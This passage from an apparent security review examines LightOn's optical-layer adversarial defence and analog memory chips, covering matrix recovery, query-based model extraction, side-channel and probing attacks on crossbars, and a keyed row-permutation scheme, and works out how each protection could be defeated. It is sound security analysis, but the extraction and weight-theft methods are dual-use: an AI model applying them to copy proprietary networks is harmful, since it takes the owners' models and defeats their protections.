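R is an unrelated random matrix, and α runs from 0 (no knowledge) to 1 (perfect knowledge). M has ones in the columns that the attacker has partly recovered and zeros elsewhere. They varied α and the share of recovered columns, and each time ran the first attack in AutoAttack with U′ in place of the unknown transpose of U.

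Robustness stayed high while the attacker knew little about the parameters, then fell abruptly as that knowledge improved. Cappelli and colleagues write that "only a crude knowledge of the parameters seems sufficient".

A rough calculation makes this plausible. Suppose that the attacker has some knowledge of every column, that U and R have the same statistics, and that the attacker uses U′ throughout the gradient calculation. For a layer with many inputs, the cosine between the true gradient and the estimated one is then about

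α² / (α² + (1 − α)²)

| α | Error in the matrix entries | Cosine between true and estimated gradient | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 141% | 0 | 90° |
| 0.25 | 106% | 0.10 | 84° |
| 0.50 | 71% | 0.50 | 60° |
| 0.75 | 35% | 0.90 | 26° |
| 0.94 | 8% | 0.996 | 5° |

The error is the size of U′ − U divided by the size of U. At α = 0.5 the error is 71%, but the gradient is only 60 degrees from the right direction, which is accurate enough for a method that takes dozens of steps. The calculation treats the signals coming back from the final layer as unrelated to U, but in a trained network they are related. The useful contributions from the 8,000 outputs should therefore add up while the errors partly cancel, so the real gradient is probably closer to the right direction than the table shows.

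If rough knowledge of the matrix is enough for an attack, the defence works only if attackers can't get even that. Cappelli and colleagues claim they can't. In their numerical experiments, the results of Gupta and colleagues' recovery method fell in the region of their map of α and recovered columns where ROPUST was still more robust than the original network. They attribute this to the difference between the true U and a matrix that reproduces the outputs, which we can test with a little algebra.

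### The gradient from a recovered row

For one camera pixel with matrix row u, the field is z = u₁x₁ + … + u_Nx_N and the brightness is y = z̄z . The product rule gives the slope with respect to input n:

∂y/∂xₙ = ūₙz + z̄uₙ = 2 Re(z̄uₙ)

The two terms are conjugates of each other, so their imaginary parts cancel. For all inputs together, the gradient is

∇y = 2 Re(z̄u), with z = u · x

Recovery from intensities leaves each row with an unknown phase and possibly with all its entries conjugated. If the attacker has e^{iθ}u instead of u, the calculated field is e^{iθ}z. Conjugating the field gives the factor e^{−iθ}, which cancels the e^{iθ} in the row:

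2 Re(e^{−iθ}z̄ · e^{iθ}uₙ) = 2 Re(z̄uₙ)

If the attacker has ū, the field is z̄ and the slope is 2 Re(zūₙ), which is unchanged because a number and its conjugate have the same real part. Neither ambiguity changes the gradient.

We can check this with the three-input row from the recovery example, u = (1 + 2i, 1 − 2i, −2 + 2i). For the pattern 101, the field is −1 + 4i and the gradient is (14, −18, 20). Multiplying the row by i gives (−2 + i, 2 + i, −2 − 2i), which changes the field to −4 − i but leaves the gradient the same.

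The camera readings alone also determine this gradient. Switching on input n when it is off changes the brightness by

2 Re(z̄uₙ) + |uₙ|²

and |uₙ|² is the reading with input n alone. In the example, the pattern 101 gives 17 and 111 gives 4, a change of −13. Subtracting |u₂|² = 5 gives −18, the second entry of the gradient. A matrix that reproduces the readings for all binary inputs must therefore also give the correct gradient for every binary input.

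An attacker with device access could skip recovering U and measure gradients directly, by displaying the current bits and then flipping them one at a time. With 512 inputs, this takes 513 exposures per gradient, or about 26,000 for a 50-step attack on one image. Recovering the whole matrix takes about 31,000 exposures, but the recovered matrix can be used for every image, so recovery is better for attacking more than one.

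### Why the published test may understate the attack

Even with the algebra, a real recovery could be too inaccurate to be useful. A recovered matrix can give bad gradients if it predicts the readings only roughly, or only for the patterns that the attacker has displayed. But there are reasons to doubt where Cappelli and colleagues placed the recovery method on their map. The reasons below are inferred from their description, because nobody has published the experiment that would settle the question.

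One reason is how the attack used the recovered matrix. The gradient formula uses u twice, once in the field z and once in the factor uₙ, and the phases cancel only if both come from the same matrix. According to Cappelli and colleagues, U′ replaced the transpose of U on the backward pass, but they don't mention calculating the field from U′. In a simulation, where the true field is available, it would be easy to combine the true z with a recovered row. In the example, combining the true field −1 + 4i with the row multiplied by i gives (12, 4, −12), which has two of the three signs wrong even though the recovered row is perfect.

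A real attacker would not use this combination, because the camera never reveals the phase of z. They would have to calculate the field from the recovered matrix, and the phases would then cancel. The attacker can use the recovered matrix to calculate the field in the forward pass and to replace the transpose in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA works much better when the forward pass goes through the real layer, so an attacker with only a rough matrix should still take the brightness values from the device. With an accurate matrix, a fully digital attack would work just as well.

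Another reason is that a recovered matrix can be meaningfully compared with U entry by entry only after each row is rotated and conjugated to match. Without that step, the random phases of different rows cancel on average, and a conjugated row has almost no correlation with the original, so even a perfect recovery would give α close to 0. Cappelli and colleagues describe the gap between correct outputs and correct parameters as "a significant limitation for attackers", but they don't mention aligning the rows. If they didn't align them, some or all of the gap could come from differences in phase and conjugation that don't affect the outputs.

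The company's own numbers support the same conclusion. It reports a 32% error for a layer with about 16,000 inputs. If that error applied to the matrix entries, α would be 0.77 and the gradient would be within about 23 degrees of the true one, which is far more than crude knowledge of the matrix. This is only a rough guide, because the 32% describes reconstructed images. But the errors were smaller for smaller layers, and ROPUST's layer is smaller than any that Gupta and colleagues timed.

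Good anchors are harder to build in a small layer, so this recovery method might do worse on 512 inputs than its results on larger layers suggest. But the attacker could instead use the Bayesian algorithm that Drémeau and colleagues tested, which predicted real camera readings well with only 900 inputs. The attacker could also repeat the measurements, since a complete set of exposures for ROPUST's layer takes about 16 seconds.

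A direct experiment would be to recover U from a physical OPU of the size used in ROPUST, calculate both the field and the transpose from the recovered matrix, and run PGD. If robustness stayed high, the researchers' claim would be much stronger. If it fell to the level seen in the simulation where the attacker knew U, keeping the matrix secret would protect the network only until someone with access to the device recovered it, which would take less than a minute.

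### Current standards for testing a defence

Athalye and colleagues recommend that designers of a defence state exactly what the attacker knows, make claims that others can check, and try an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with full knowledge of the finished defence. They also object to artificial limits on the attacker's computing time. Their own attacks ran for 100 to 10,000 steps, continuing until the results stopped improving, whereas LightOn's first tests used 50 steps.

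LightOn's researchers went further towards these standards than many others. They published code for the first design, tried several kinds of attack and proposed phase retrieval as an attack on their own defence. The phase retrieval attack is adaptive in principle, but its weak point is the step from the idealised model to a real recovery.

Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs that a defence only hides its gradients, including query attacks that beat gradient attacks and very large perturbations that don't always succeed. The LightOn results don't clearly show whether the first sign is present, because the query tests used a simulated layer with 2,000 inputs and the gradient tests used a real one with 512. Even if the sign were absent, the defence could still be hiding its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense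 of Security*, warn that researchers had started to treat these signs as a complete test, although some defences that hide their gradients show none of them.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, found that many robustness tests rely on unverified attack code, mismatched models and unequal computing budgets. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks implementations of gradient attacks under identical conditions so researchers can choose a strong one. AttackBench would help an attacker against ROPUST only if the attacker already had a good substitute for the optical layer, because even the best gradient attack fails if the gradients are unrelated to the network.

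*Keep It Real* (2025) gives an example of how much the substitute matters. It tested defences that compress and restore an image before classifying it. One did well against gradients calculated through the defence itself, but failed against query attacks and against gradients from a separate neural network that stood in for the defence. Another stayed robust against all these attacks, and exact gradients were usually the most effective against it, which is good evidence that its robustness was real. The equivalent test for an OPU network would take gradients from a surrogate fitted to measurements from the device, rather than from a random matrix.

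*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on robustness testing, describes the detection of hidden gradients as a still-developing area, with no single method that covers deterministic, randomised and other systems. Designers and critics therefore have to work out attacks for each defence separately.

No independent group seems to have done this for LightOn's defence as of October 2026. All the robustness results for VGG-OPU and ROPUST come from the company's researchers and their academic co-authors, who used small images throughout. A critic would need an optical layer to repeat the white-box tests exactly, but could check the phase retrieval attack in simulation with only a random matrix, a model of the camera's rounding and noise, and a published recovery algorithm.

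## Copying the network without recovering the matrix

A functional copy of a network can have different parameters from the original and can be entirely digital. LightOn's researchers didn't test their defence against copying, so the evidence in this section comes from how the optical layer works and from attacks on other networks.

### Training a student on the victim's answers

With query access, an attacker can submit images to the victim, record its answers and train a new network, called the student, to reproduce them. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the number of queries available to the attacker the query budget. Attackers can get more from this budget by querying in rounds and using earlier answers to choose more informative queries. The survey cites research that used minimal resources to reproduce performance like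 that of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model.

The thief doesn't need labelled images, because the victim's answers serve as labels. Probabilities such as 0.6 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat" give the student more to learn from than the label "dog" alone.

The optical layer does nothing to obstruct this kind of copying, because the student learns the relation between images and final answers, and U is only one step in producing those answers. An ordinary network can learn the same task, since VGG-16 was about as accurate as VGG-OPU in LightOn's tests. As an illustration, a thief who queries the network once for each image in a set the size of CIFAR-10's training set makes 50,000 queries, whether the layer has 8,000 outputs or a million. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on a network with an OPU, so the number of queries actually needed is unknown.

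The student's fidelity, meaning how often it agrees with the victim, differs from its accuracy. Suppose victim and student each classify 85% of images correctly, which is about the accuracy of the better VGG-OPU in the transfer tests. Their agreement could range from 70% of images, if they never err on the same one, to 100%, if they make identical errors. The distinction matters mainly to a thief preparing adversarial examples.

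### Keeping the stolen layers and replacing the matrix

A thief who has stolen the digital weights lacks only the random matrix, and could fill the gap in four steps:

1. Draw a new matrix U′ from the same distribution.
2. Run a set of images through the stolen layers and reduce the results to bits.
3. Calculate |U′x|² for each image.
4. Train a new final layer on these outputs.

The stolen final layer, W₃, doesn't work with U′ because it was trained to work with U. But for ten classes it has only 80,000 weights, so it is easy to replace.

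The owner does the same after changing the matrix. Cappelli and colleagues present this as an advantage for the defender and don't discuss what it means for theft. It is a fairly safe inference that a thief can do the same, because the procedure uses nothing the thief lacks except suitable data.

In LightOn's transfer tests, researchers added the optical processing unit (OPU) to convolutional layers trained without any optics and lost no accuracy, so the features from those layers can't have depended on a particular random matrix U.

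The thief needs correctly labelled images of the kind the network classifies. Unlabelled images are enough if the thief can query the victim and use its answers as labels. Studies of model theft often assume that the thief has a small part of the original training data. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) considers attackers with 10% and 1% of it, which for CIFAR-10 would be 5,000 and 500 images. With so few images, fitting 80,000 weights risks memorising them. The thief could instead leave out the random layer and train a simple classifier directly on the 512 features, which takes only 5,120 weights.

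Regularly replacing the matrix, which LightOn suggested as a way to stay ahead of recovery, wouldn't disable a copy of this kind, because the copy has its own matrix.

### Why another random matrix works as well

The final layer combines the camera's readings y into scores, and training changes its weights by ΔW₃ = −eyᵀ for each image. If the weights start at zero, each row of W₃ is a weighted sum of the readings from training. Each score for a new image is then a weighted sum of the dot products between its readings and those of the training images, so the random layer affects the scores only through these dot products.

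The product of two sets of readings, averaged over the M pixels, is

(1/M)(y₁y′₁ + y₂y′₂ + … + y_My′_M)

where y belongs to the input x and y′ to the input x′. In *Kernel computations from large-scale random features obtained by Optical Processing Units*, Ohana, Wacker and colleagues proved that if the entries of U have unit variance, this average approaches

‖x‖²‖x′‖² + (x·x′)²

as M grows. The formula contains the two inputs but not U. A function of this kind, which measures the similarity of two inputs, is known as a kernel.

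The proof uses the fact that a complex Gaussian distribution looks the same from every direction. For two inputs of length one with an angle θ between them, the fields at a pixel can be written as a and a cos θ + b sin θ, where a and b are independent random numbers. Squaring and multiplying the magnitudes gives one term with |a|⁴, which averages 2, one with |a|²|b|², which averages 1, and a cross term that averages zero. The total is

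2 cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 + cos²θ

and restoring the lengths of the inputs gives the formula above.

For binary inputs, ‖x‖² is the number of ones and x·x′ is the number of ones in the same positions. Suppose that x and x′ each have 256 ones and share 128 of them, as two random patterns of 512 bits would on average. The kernel is then

256 × 256 + 128² = 65,536 + 16,384 = 81,920

If they shared 192 ones, it would be 65,536 + 36,864 = 102,400. Every large random matrix gives nearly these values, so the final layer can distinguish similar inputs from dissimilar ones equally well with any such matrix.

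A real layer has a limited number of pixels, so its products deviate from the kernel. The same paper gives a formula for higher powers of the readings, which also determines the size of the deviation. In the example with 128 shared ones, the product at a single pixel has a standard deviation of about 2.07 times its mean. Averaging over M independent pixels divides this by √M:

| Outputs (M) | Typical deviation | Deviation from 81,920 |
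|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2.3% | 1,900 |
| 100,000 | 0.65% | 540 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.21% | 170 |

At 8,000 outputs, the deviation is roughly a tenth of the difference between sharing 128 ones and sharing 192. Correlations between neighbouring camera pixels would make the deviation somewhat larger. With more outputs, U takes more work to recover, but the particular U also matters less, which helps anyone who replaces the matrix.

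Ohana, Wacker and colleagues also compared a physical OPU with a simulated one whose matrix was unrelated. They extracted features from CIFAR-10 images with networks trained on other pictures, turned the features into bits, and trained a linear classifier on 10,000 random outputs. The table shows the results for two sets of 512 features, the same number of inputs as in LightOn's white-box tests.

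| Source of the 512 features | Error with physical OPU | Error with simulated OPU | Error without random layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 12.3% | 11.6% | 14.7% |
| VGG-16 | 30.2% | 29.8% | 34.8% |

For each of the twelve feature sets in the experiment, the physical device's error rate was 0.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher than the simulation's. A thief with a digital substitute might therefore end up with a slightly better classifier than the owner's. The researchers attribute a similar gap on another dataset, made up of clothing pictures, partly to the camera's rounding. In their simulations on that dataset, results hardly varied between different random matrices.

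A thief could even calculate the kernel directly, without a random matrix. With 50,000 training images, that requires computing it for 2.5 billion pairs, which a large server can handle. On the one set of CIFAR-10 features for which the researchers report the optical kernel's error, it was 12.9%, compared with 15.2% for the simulated layer and 16.4% for the physical one.

The kernel argument is exact only when M is very large and the final layer starts at zero. In practice, two refitted networks would disagree on some borderline images, and no published experiment measures how many.

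A refitted copy might also produce better adversarial examples than the attacks LightOn tried. LightOn's BPDA attack kept the victim's W₃ and put an unrelated matrix in front of it, so the gradients through that pair were close to random. A thief who fits a new final layer to the new matrix gets a pair that approximates the function the victim's pair computes from the bits. Its gradients should therefore point in a similar direction, even though the thief has never measured the device. Neither LightOn paper reports such a test.

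### Fitting the optical and final layers as one function

Refitting on ordinary labels gives a copy that is about as accurate as the victim, but a thief who wants the victim's mistakes can use the layer's formula. Each class score is a weighted sum of camera readings, so like them it is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs:

s = Σ qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

with one term for each pair of inputs and one for each single input. The coefficients q combine U and W₃, and someone who knows them can calculate the scores without knowing U.

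For N inputs there are N(N + 1)/2 coefficients per class, or 131,328 when N is 512. A thief with the digital weights can calculate the bits for any image, so each query to the victim gives a linear equation in the unknown coefficients for each of the ten classes. If the victim returns scores, the thief needs at least 131,328 queries, fewer than three for each CIFAR-10 training image. Probabilities work too, because the differences between their logarithms equal the differences between scores. Ordinary images may never produce some combinations of bits, which leaves some coefficients undetermined, but those coefficients don't affect the scores for ordinary images.

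All this follows from the formula y = |Ux|² and ignores noise, which would raise the number of queries. Nobody appears to have tried it on a real device. It would also become much harder with a larger layer, because the number of queries grows with the square of N:

| Inputs | Exposures to recover U with device access | Minimum queries to fit the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 31,000 | 131,000 |
| 16,384 | 507,000 | 134 million |
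| 1 million | 31 million | 500 billion |

At the OPU's maximum rate of 1,900 queries per second, the last figure comes to more than eight years. A large optical layer would therefore offer real protection against this method, but it wouldn't stop a thief from training a student or refitting the classifier.

The owner can also return less precise answers. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) found that rounding probabilities to two or three decimal places weakened equation-solving attacks, but they still did far better than retraining on labels alone.

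### How attackers extract digital networks exactly

A thief with neither the digital weights nor the device could still try to extract the network exactly by querying it. Cryptographers have made rapid progress on such attacks against digital networks. Carlini and colleagues' method in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* relies on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. As the input moves along a straight line, the output changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off, which abruptly changes the rate. The attacker compares slopes at different points on the line and keeps halving the interval until they locate the switching point.

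The weights follow from small steps around that point. Suppose that a neuron computes ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂ − 1) and that the network multiplies the result by 2. The neuron switches at x = (1, 1). The attacker picks a direction d, takes a small step ε each way and calculates

[f(x + εd) + f(x − εd) − 2f(x)] / ε

Every neuron that doesn't switch nearby contributes a straight line, which cancels out. The result is 6 when only x₁ changes and 4 when only x₂ changes, so the sizes of the two weights are in the ratio 3 to 2. When both inputs increase together, the result is 2. It would have been 10 if the weights had the same sign, so their signs differ. The attacker now knows the weights up to a common factor. The attacker doesn't need to know the factor's size, but needs a separate test to find its sign, which determines the side of the switching point where the neuron is active.

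After recovering all the neurons in a layer, the attacker can calculate that layer's output for any input and treat the next layer as the first. Carlini and colleagues extracted a digit classifier with about 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. The copy's output never differed from the victim's by more than about 0.00000003.

The computation they needed to find the signs grew exponentially with the number of neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reduced this to polynomial time and applied its methods to a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. Later work also covers some smooth activation functions, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026).

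Attackers no longer need to know the size of each layer either. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026), Shen, Chen and colleagues guess the number of neurons in a layer and raise the guess step by step. If the guess is too high by three, the weights recovered for the next layer end in exactly three zeros.

### Attacks that use only labels

Many services return only a label, so the attacker can find only the decision boundary, where the label changes. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) described an early attack under this restriction. The computation required grows with 2 to the power n² + n for n neurons, which is already 2¹¹⁰ for ten, so the researchers tested it on tiny networks.

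*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) reduced the computation needed for extraction by using the shape of the decision boundary. In a ReLU network, the boundary is made of flat pieces, and it bends where a neuron switches on or off. An attacker can work out a neuron's weights by collecting many of the bends it causes.

Depth limits this approach. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) found neurons in deeper layers that are almost always active. A neuron causes a bend only when it switches, and observing one of these neurons switch can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with depth. The attacker can't ignore them, because their weights still affect every later layer. The researchers infer these neurons' influence from switching points in the next layer.

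The same three researchers then reported the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks from queries alone (*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, 2026). The networks had four or six hidden layers of only 16 neurons each. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs.

Numerical precision also limits extraction. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and small or simple networks, and considers them inapplicable to its own larger convolutional networks, which use 16 bits. Rounding the output hides the small differences that the original attack measures. But *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) cites the label-only attacks as evidence that rounding alone doesn't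 generally prevent extraction. That paper also bypasses a defence that trains neurons to have similar weights so that attackers struggle to tell which measurements belong to which neuron.

### Which steps fail at the optical layer

The search for switching points fails in an OPU network because the binary step keeps the output constant until a bit flips, and then the output jumps. A ReLU that switches in an earlier layer therefore does not change the output's slope.

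The jumps are informative, though. A bit flips when one weighted sum in the layer before the OPU crosses zero. The images where that sum is zero form a surface that bends wherever an earlier ReLU switches. A label-only attack uses similar bends in the decision boundary, and an attacker who could trace these surfaces might use their bends in the same way.

The host calculates the bits digitally, so camera noise doesn't move the surfaces and only makes a jump harder to detect. With 512 inputs, one flipped bit typically changes the camera readings at thousands of pixels by about five levels each, so 8-bit rounding is unlikely to hide the change if the service returns precise scores.

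Input precision is a bigger obstacle. In the published attacks, the attacker can submit arbitrary real numbers, but an ordinary image file allows only 256 values per colour channel. The convolutional part of VGG-16 is also about twelve times larger than the 1.2-million-parameter network and has a different structure. Exact extraction by queries alone therefore looks infeasible for VGG-OPU, but also for the undefended VGG-16.

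An attacker who got past the digital layers would reach the quadratic function of the bits. The ReLU methods would not work on it because it has no switching points, but the attacker could solve linear equations instead. Noise would prevent the copy from matching the victim to many decimal places, but such a match would have no practical meaning because the victim's own outputs vary between runs.

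Working backwards from the output doesn't help. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) recovered the final layer of commercial language models by exploiting how this layer turns a shorter list of numbers into a longer list of scores. The scores can then vary in only a limited number of independent ways, which reveals the layer's structure. VGG-OPU's final layer does the opposite, reducing 8,000 readings to 10 or 100 scores.

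An owner worried only about this kind of extraction can also disrupt the search for switching points with digital defences, which need no optics. Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga (2020), in *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models*, insert small dummy networks that pass on their input almost unchanged, with a little noise. These create extra switching points that the attacker has to sort from the real ones.

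### Evidence from partly concealed digital models

Some digital systems also hide a small part of a network, using a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor that the rest of the computer can't read. TEEs are slow at large matrix multiplications, so designers run most of the computation on an ordinary graphics processor and keep only a few weights, or the key for unscrambling them, in the TEE. An intruder who sees everything outside the TEE is in much the same position as a thief with the digital weights of an OPU network.

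Several of these designs have failed. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) systematically tested existing schemes and found exploitable weaknesses. A later target, NNSplitter, replaces about 0.002% of the weights with false values and hides the true ones. Zheng and colleagues describe how attackers find the false values. When a trained layer's weights are sorted by size, they form a smooth curve, and the altered weights stand out from it as clusters. The attacker then retrains only the altered weights.

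Other schemes scramble all the weights, for instance by changing their order and scale. Owners often start from a public model and adjust it to their own task, which leaves the private weights close to the public ones. The ArrowMatch attack, described in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026), compares the scrambled columns with the public model to identify each one. ArrowCloak adds a further mask to the weights, but *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes an attack that breaks it by exploiting the mask's simple structure.

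Zheng and colleagues propose another scheme and claim that it reduces thieves to random guessing. Their preprint is unfinished (the abstract still contains a note to insert a final figure), so the claim needs independent testing.

Comparing the network with a public model wouldn't reveal U, because no public matrix resembles it. But a public starting point makes ROPUST even easier to copy, because Cappelli and colleagues built it entirely from public models and data. A competitor could build an equivalent network without stealing anything or sending a query.

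*No Privacy Left Outside* recommends separating the private part of a model from the public part before training, so that the shielded layers contain what the network learned from private data. LightOn's design instead stores the trained weights in ordinary files and keeps only random numbers in the protected component.

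## Analog memory chips: reading out weights, keyed layouts and noise

Unlike an OPU, an analog memory chip can hold the trained weights themselves. Recovering them is also mathematically easier, because the chip outputs plain weighted sums with no missing phases.

### How a crossbar multiplies by currents

In a crossbar, the inputs are voltages on the rows, the weights are the conductances of the devices, and the currents add up along each column. The current in column j is

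Iⱼ = G₁ⱼV₁ + G₂ⱼV₂ + … + G_NⱼV_N

where Gᵢⱼ is the conductance of the device at row i and column j. Suppose that a column has only two devices, with conductances of 20 and 50 microsiemens. Voltages of 0.1 and 0.2 volts produce currents of 2 and 10 microamperes, so the column carries 12. A converter at the end of the column turns this current into a digital number.

Conductances can't be negative, so a chip stores the positive and negative parts of a weight in separate devices and subtracts one current from the other. In the IBM chip that Lammie and colleagues used, each cell has four phase-change devices, two for each part. According to *The Role of Phase-Change Memory in Edge Computing and Analog In-Memory Computing*, the material in these devices switches reversibly between a disordered and a crystalline state, and one device can store more than two levels.

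Phase-change memory keeps its state when the power is off, which saves energy but leaves the weights in a stolen chip. The owner can't simply encrypt them, as Huang, Peng and colleagues (2020) explain in *New Security Challenges on Machine Learning Inference Engine*, because the devices must hold the raw values for the currents to add up correctly. Decrypting the weights before each use would mean reading them out row by row, which would defeat the purpose of computing inside the memory.

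The maker also knows the weights before writing them into the chip. Lammie and colleagues, for example, first adjusted the target conductances in software and stored them as ordinary floating-point numbers. Anyone who steals a file of these numbers has nearly everything needed to copy the network.

### Recovering the weights by least squares

In the two-device example, an attacker who knows the voltages has one equation for the unknown conductances a and b: 0.1a + 0.2b = 12. Swapping the voltages gives a current of 9 microamperes, so 0.2a + 0.1b = 9. Together the equations have one solution, a = 20 and b = 50.

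A tile with 256 rows and 256 columns holds 65,536 weights. Each input produces 256 readings, one per column, so 256 linearly independent inputs give as many equations as unknown weights. If the converters add a constant offset to each column, one more input with all voltages at zero reveals it.

The attacker could switch on one row at a time and read its weights directly, but with 8-bit converters the readings would be crude. The converter's 256 levels must cover the sum of 256 products, so a single weight may change the reading by only a few levels. Inputs that switch on all the rows together make better use of the range.

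Real readings also contain noise, so the attacker uses more inputs than the minimum and finds the matrix that fits all the readings best. If the columns of X are the inputs and the columns of Y are the corresponding readings, ordinary least squares gives

Ĝ = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹

Here Ĝ is the estimated matrix, with one row for each column of the crossbar. Suppose that the inputs follow a bell curve and that each reading has independent noise equal to a fraction r of its typical size. For N rows and B inputs, the typical error of a recovered weight, relative to the typical size of the weights, is then about

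r√(N / (B − N − 1))

With 256 rows and 10% noise, this gives:

| Inputs | Error in the recovered weights |
|---|---|
| 300 | 24% |
| 512 | 10% |
| 2,000 | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 1.6% |

Lammie and colleagues used 2,000 random inputs per tile, or about eight per row, when they attacked their own chip. At that rate, measuring all 64 tiles of the IBM chip would take 128,000 multiplications. By comparison, Gupta and colleagues used up to 60 exposures per input on an OPU.

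Lammie and colleagues point out that the same calculation works on values measured during normal operation, so the attacker doesn't have to choose the inputs. A convolutional layer reuses its weights at every position in an image, so a layer with a 32 × 32 output supplies 1,024 pairs of inputs and readings per image. Neighbouring positions have similar inputs, though, so the attacker would need more pairs than with random inputs.

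This method finds the weights the tile actually applies, including any write errors. The conductances drift, so an attacker who needs accurate values has to repeat the measurement now and then. An attacker who only wants to steal the network can ignore small errors, because the owner's network already tolerates them.

### What leaks without access to a tile's inputs and outputs

Least squares requires device access to each tile. An attacker without it may still learn something from the chip's power consumption. In *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022) simulated such an attack on a crossbar chip. They assumed the attacker controls the inputs to the whole chip, knows the size of the tiles and the type and number of their converters, and can measure each tile's power separately. The attacker can't read individual cells. Measuring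 single tiles may require opening the chip's package.

The attacker sends one image and waits for the chip to finish before sending the next, so the power traces of different images don't overlap. Tiles that start at the same moment probably belong to the same layer. Each arriving input bit causes a recognisable jump in power, so the attacker can count the bits a tile processes. The time the converters take is another clue to the layer's size.

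The number of steps per image distinguishes fully connected layers from convolutional ones. With 8-bit inputs sent one bit at a time, a fully connected layer needs 8 steps per image, while a convolutional layer with a 28 × 28 output needs 8 × 784 = 6,272. If the input image is 32 pixels wide and the filter moves one pixel at a time without padding, an output 28 pixels wide also implies that the filter is 5 pixels wide.

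The researchers used these clues to reconstruct the complete structure of LeNet, a small early convolutional network. They recovered the types and order of its layers and the sizes of its outputs and filters, but not its weights. A thief who knew the structure could skip designing the network but would still have to train it. Knowing the structure could also help an attacker decide which tiles to measure.

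Other attacks recover more, but they target digital designs. *Extracting Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Through Power Analysis of Adder-Trees* describes an attack on memory chips that add their products with digital circuits called adder trees. The attack groups power measurements to estimate how many ones each stored weight contains, then uses the weights it has identified to find the others. It doesn't apply directly to analog columns, which have no adder tree because the currents add up on the wire. *SCARE* reports that, in simulation, different logic gates built from resistive memory have distinct power and timing signatures, which could reveal a secret circuit stored in the memory.

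An attacker with physical possession can also place tiny probes on the chip. Huang and colleagues consider it difficult to probe a single memory cell without damaging its neighbours, because the cells are so close together. The converters at the edge of the array are easier to reach. Chips typically include precise converters so that the maker can check each conductance while programming it, and an attacker who taps their outputs can read the weights. In *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (Lillis, Cohen Hoffing and Burleson, 2023), a "white-box" attacker can read individual conductances this way, which is much more access than a "white-box" attacker had in LightOn's tests.

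An attacker without probes or power measurements can still train a student model on the chip's outputs. Huang and colleagues note that an owner can't easily count queries to a device in the customer's hands. A cloud service can limit each user's queries, but someone who has bought or stolen a chip can query it for months.

### Keys that scramble the order of the weights

Since encryption would defeat the purpose of an analog array, some designers scramble the positions of the weights instead. This may stop an attacker who reads the memory cells but not one who runs the chip. In *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems*, Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues (2026) warn that studies of new devices often report variability, noise or robustness without defining what the attacker knows, can access or wants.

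Rahman and Burleson (2025), in *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays*, propose a circuit called the Keyed Permutor. It relies on the fact that a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms:

1. The maker writes the rows of weights into the crossbar in a scrambled order.
2. A secret key tells the permutor which physical row should receive each input.
3. With the correct key, every input meets its own weights and the columns produce the correct sums.
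4. Someone who reads the cells without the key sees all the weights but doesn't know which row belongs to which input.

For an array with 128 rows, the researchers give about 2¹⁰⁹ possible keys, which is too many to try them all. The rows could be ordered in about 2⁷¹⁶ ways, but the circuit rearranges them only within groups of three to save transistors. Each group has six possible orders, so 42 groups have 6⁴², or about 2¹⁰⁹, combinations.

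If the wiring fixes the groups, as this calculation suggests, an attacker may not have to search the whole key space. Testing one group at a time would take at most 6 × 42 = 252 trials, but the attacker would need a way to tell whether a single group is correct, for instance by comparing one column's output with a prediction from the stored weights.

An attacker who can send inputs through the working permutor doesn't need the key, because the circuit puts every input on the correct row and least squares returns the weights in their proper order. If the attacker has already read the scrambled cells, switching on the inputs one at a time shows which row each one goes to. The last input can only go to the remaining row, so 127 measurements are enough to reveal the complete order.

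The key therefore protects a stolen chip, or a memory dump from one, if the attacker does not have the key. Rahman and Burleson say the owner must store the key securely and change it from time to time. A new key protects the layout only if the rows move too, so the owner would have to rewrite the array with each change.

Their other proposal adds two columns that store a fixed pattern instead of network weights. These watermark columns produce known currents, which the owner can check to show that a chip contains a copy of the protected array. The designers give them the same structure as ordinary columns and vary their position to make them hard to find. The columns don't prevent extraction, and a thief who transfers the network to software can remove the watermark by leaving out any columns that don't affect the answers.

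Rahman and Burleson simulated both mechanisms at three sizes of transistor technology. In a 256 × 128 array, the column current fell by 8.8%, the delay rose by 5.5% and the power consumption rose by 9.8%. They used arbitrary weights rather than trained ones because the simulations were meant to measure the circuit's overhead. The results show that the protection adds little overhead but not how strong it is, because Rahman and Burleson don't report an attack on either mechanism.

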